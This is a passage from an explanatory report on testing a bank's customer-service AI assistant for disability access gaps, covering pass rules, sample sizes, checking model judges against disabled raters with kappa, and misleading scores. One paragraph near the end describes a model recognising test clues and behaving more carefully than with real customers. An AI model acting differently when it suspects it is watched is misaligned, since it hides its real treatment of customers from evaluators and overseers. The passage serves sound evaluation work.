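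The best pass rule is probably to fail the assistant if any group meets a systematic block, or if the upper end of any group's interval exceeds a margin that the bank has agreed with disabled people in advance. A mean score is still useful for tracking whether a new version is better than the last one, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether customers can be left with that version.

Using the upper end of the interval stops a bank from passing just because it ran too few tests. Suppose that in 40 pairs of conversations, five pairs succeed only in the version without the need and four only in the version with it. The gap is 2.5 points and far from significant, but the interval runs from about −12 to 17 points, which is too wide to show much about the true gap.

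### How many conversations are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap to detect and on how often the two halves of a pair have different results. Kotawala's formula for comparing two models on the same questions works equally well for the two halves of a paired test:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − g²) / g²

Here g is the gap and D is the share of pairs with different results, which was 48 out of 200, or 0.24, in the worked example. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. If D stays at 0.24, the formula gives these numbers:

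| Gap to detect | Pairs per group | Conversations for five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40 | 400 |
| 16 points | 66 | 660 |
| 10 points | 181 | 1,810 |
| 5 points | 746 | 7,460 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many conversations. The 200 pairs in the example were plenty to detect the overall gap, but 40 pairs per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more.

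Testing five groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%. Setting the significance level at 1% per group brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but it raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap by about half, to 269 per group.

Standard calculators can give the wrong sample size for paired tests. Kotawala describes a shortcut in which people take a calculator's figure for two separate samples and reduce it to allow for the pairing. For accuracies of 65% and 60%, this shortcut gave 515 questions with three common tools, about half the 1,028 needed.

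At 15 minutes each, 1,810 conversations would take people about 450 hours, so simulated users are the practical way to look for gaps of this size. A few disabled testers can still detect a serious barrier quickly. If an assistant stops half of the customers with a particular need, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five testers with that need will run into the problem.

Evaluators can also use the budget to repeat the same conversation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of answers collected per question. Repeats reduce the noise from variation in the model's answers, but they can't make up for testing too few kinds of dispute.

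### Checking a model judge against disabled raters

Software can count turns, words and opened disputes, but deciding whether a reply talks down to a customer requires reading it. With 1,810 conversations to read, the evaluator will probably use a model as the judge, and first has to check whether its judgments match those of disabled people.

Checking an AI judge against non-disabled people's ratings isn't enough. Phutane and colleagues found no significant difference between non-disabled people's toxicity ratings and those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, so a bank that had checked one of these judges against its non-disabled staff could easily have approved it. But the ratings of the study's four models, all from 2024, correlated only weakly to moderately with those of disabled people (between 0.36 and 0.51, where 1 would be perfect). The models did well on openly hostile comments but tended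 to miss patronising ones, which a customer-facing assistant is more likely to produce.

To check a judge, the evaluator picks a sample of conversations and has several people who share the customer's disability mark each one separately against the written rule. The judge then marks the same conversations. Simple agreement between them is misleading when faults are rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

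κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In another invented example, disabled raters find that the assistant talks down to the customer in 20 of 100 conversations. The judge flags 14 conversations, of which 10 are among the raters' 20. The two agree on 10 faults and 76 clean conversations, or 86%. Chance agreement is the probability that both would say yes or both would say no if they marked at random at these rates:

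0.20 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.716

Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716) = 0.51. The judge agrees with people 86% of the time but misses half the faults. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) includes a study with the same problem: agreement was 80%, but kappa was only 0.59. The average kappa across the ten studies that reported one was 0.76, so model judges can work well.

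An average across different rules can be as misleading for judges as it is for customers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Among the individual criteria, kappa was highest (0.97) for whether the reply failed to refer the person for help and lowest (0.34) for whether it embellished. The panel did no better than its best member, Gemini, which had a kappa of 0.75. A bank may find that it can trust a judge to check whether the assistant told a customer to phone, but not whether it was condescending.

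Agreement among several model judges is weak evidence that they would agree with people. In *NormasTCU* (2026), models and people rated the relevance of search results in Brazilian Portuguese. Kappa was 0.63 to 0.91 among the models but only 0.32 to 0.53 between models and people. Kappa among the people was 0.55 to 0.73, so inconsistent human ratings alone don't explain the gap.

The right standard for a judge's agreement with people is how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports both, with a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people and 0.76 between people. On some questions, people agree too little for any judge to match them. The disabled annotators in Microsoft's DisaBench, for example, had a kappa of only 0.09 on pity. For a question like that, it is better to have people read a small sample and to report how many of them objected.

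Judges can answer a narrow question, such as "Did the assistant ask this customer to phone after they said they couldn't? Quote the sentence", much more reliably than a broad one, such as "Was the assistant inclusive?" In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026), model judges agreed closely with trained annotators when they verified specific pieces of text.

A judge's bias can also create a completion gap or hide one. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess 3,000 real contact centre conversations, then changed details about the human agent that shouldn't matter, such as a name or a mention of using a screen reader. On average, the models reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts. Some of those reversals may be inconsistency,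 since a model can change its verdict on an identical transcript. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly. The evaluator can run the same check by adding an irrelevant mention of a disability to a transcript and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The judge should also be a different model from the one under test. In one run, Deng and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna as the assistant, the simulated customer and the judge, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

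### Ways a score can mislead

An assistant can score well because the test makes the access need too obvious. AccessEval's questions use phrases such as "as a person with speech impairments". Real customers are more likely to write "can we do this by message, I can't really talk", or to mention an operation in passing. Simulated users can make the wording even less natural. *Lost in Simulation* found that they were particularly poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and that the disparity grew with age.

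The remedy is to pay disabled people to write the customers' messages, and to score direct statements, indirect signs and unstated needs separately. Separate scoring triples the number of conversations needed for the same precision in each category. Realistic messages also make the pairs less closely matched, because the two messages may differ in tone and length as well as in the need.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. Clues could include an account with no history, a shop called "Example Store" or a customer who gives every relevant fact in the first message. The half of a pair with the access need is probably easier to recognise, since a scripted disability looks like a test of fairness. The model may therefore be more careful in that half, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. If it were equally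 careful in both halves, the gap might change little.

Realistic accounts and messages remove many of the clues that a conversation is a test. The evaluator can then score a sample of real conversations with the same rules to see whether failures are more common there. These conversations may contain health information, and the bank needs a lawful basis for using them. Real conversations also don't come in matched pairs, so the evaluator can use them to find out whether the test results are too good, but not to measure a completion gap.

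When the measures are combined into a single index, the ranking can depend on how they are weighted, and better test conversations can't fix that. Suppose Bank A scores 90 for completion and 50 for handoffs, while Bank B scores 70 and 80. If completion counts for 70% of the index, Bank A leads 78 to 73. If it counts for 30%, Bank B leads 77 to 62. When the weights are secret, as in the Kindlee index, readers can't tell whether a ranking reflects how the banks treat customers or how the company that compiled it weighted the scores.

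In Deng and colleagues' tests, GLM 5.3 Flash scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on meeting customers' needs (74.9 against 71.0) but completed only 56% of tasks, compared with 87%. Someone choosing an assistant needs both numbers, because an average would hide the trade-off. An evaluator who has to produce an index should publish the weights and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weightings. Published weights make the index easier to game, because a supplier can concentrate on whatever counts most. Keeping the measures separate avoids that, but then a bank's board gets five numbers for each group of customers instead of one.
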